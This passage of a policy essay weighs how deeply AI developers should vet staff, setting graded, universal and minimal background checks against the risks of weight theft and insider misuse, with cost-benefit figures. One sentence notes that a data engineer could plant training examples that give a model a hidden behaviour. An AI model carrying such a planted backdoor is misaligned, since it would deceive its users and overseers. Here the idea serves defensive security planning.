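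The grades would also go out of date. The general gap was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and it grew to 93 days a month later. Whenever an important model appeared, the developer would have to decide whether to move its own models between columns. It would rarely need to vet anyone again, because a person cleared to a higher level can also do work that needs a lower one. Relaxing a grade would mainly reduce the vetting newcomers need.

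The table grades people by their access to a finished model, so it would still leave some people out, including the researchers who design training methods. An engineer who prepares training data may have no access to the finished weights but could plant examples that give the model a hidden behaviour. The developer has to grade such people by the harm they could do.

### The case for strict vetting of everyone

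A developer could avoid judging how much vetting each position needs by giving everyone the deepest check. One argument for doing so is that people can gain access beyond what they were vetted for when they change jobs, overhear conversations or borrow passwords. An intelligence service that cannot recruit an engineer may also try the engineer's assistant, and under a graded scheme it can look for a position the developer has graded too low.

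This argument becomes stronger as developers automate their own research. Thiergart and colleagues plan for a company whose most valuable models design and run experiments internally. Besides the weights, such a company has to protect its research software, its training data and the models' answers, which an outsider could use to train a similar model. Far more employees may then be able to do serious harm than the few who can copy the weights.

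Strict vetting of everyone can pass the rule if enough staff could do serious harm. Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, each of whom could do $1 billion of harm, and its controls stop half of all attempts. Vetting them all at the top level would prevent an average of $20 million of harm and impose a burden of $14 million. But if only 100 of them could do that much harm and the rest could do very little, it would prevent about $1 million of harm for the same burden.

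Whether it is proportionate to vet all staff deeply depends on how many of them can reach something valuable. If a payroll clerk could reach the model weights, the developer would do better to close that route than to interview the clerk's friends. Closing it protects the weights from a disloyal clerk who passes vetting and from a hacker who steals the clerk's password. Some companies may be unable to separate the knowledge their staff share. Those companies would have a much better reason to vet all their researchers deeply, though probably not their accountants.

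Uniform vetting would also drive some people away. If it wrongly refused one honest applicant in 100, the developer would turn away about 20 honest people while filling its 2,000 posts, and others would not apply. Khawam and Schnabel warn that foreign researchers may go elsewhere if they expect restrictions on their work. China runs programmes to recruit them and has approached leading researchers with no previous ties to the country.

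### The case for almost no vetting

The case against matching vetting depth to access depth is that evidence that deeper vetting works is lacking, while technical limits restrict honest and dishonest people alike. A critic could reasonably conclude that a developer should confirm people's identities, control what they can do, and spend nothing on judging their character.

The short lead over open-weight models makes this argument stronger. High-risk investigations in the United States took an average of 82 days in the spring of 2026. If an investigation began the day a closed model came out, and an equivalent open-weight model followed 93 days later, the applicant would get access only 11 days before the open-weight release. Vetting would have delayed useful research for nearly all of the period in which it could have prevented anything.

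One developer's caution also has little effect on what others publish. Özcan and colleagues note that one company may consider a model too dangerous to release while another freely publishes a similar one. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2024 analysis by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, similarly says that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries that can build such models do not restrict them. NTIA was discussing limits on publishing weights, but the point applies equally to vetting.

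Vetting can also do harm. Kembery and colleagues worry that overly strict access rules could concentrate power over AI in a few hands and delay safety research at an important time, while models are still relatively safe to study. A developer that chooses its own vetting criteria might use them to keep out critics. Hallam could lose a year's work to a mistaken record, and the public would never learn about the fault she might have found.

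These objections are strong for Hallam and her student, and justify very light checks for both. They are weaker for the engineer. The developer's strongest internal model may be well ahead of anything the public can use, and a foreign government that stole it would gain that lead at once. The developer can also vet the engineer before the model exists, so the 82 days need not shorten that lead.

A developer cannot replace all trust in people with technical controls, because somebody has to run the controls. If 20 operators can raise the bandwidth limit or sign new programs, vetting all of them at the top level would add a burden of about $140,000. For a model whose theft could do $3 billion of harm, this vetting would satisfy the rule even if it stopped only 5% of the operators who would misuse their access, provided that other controls stopped no more than half of those operators' attempts.
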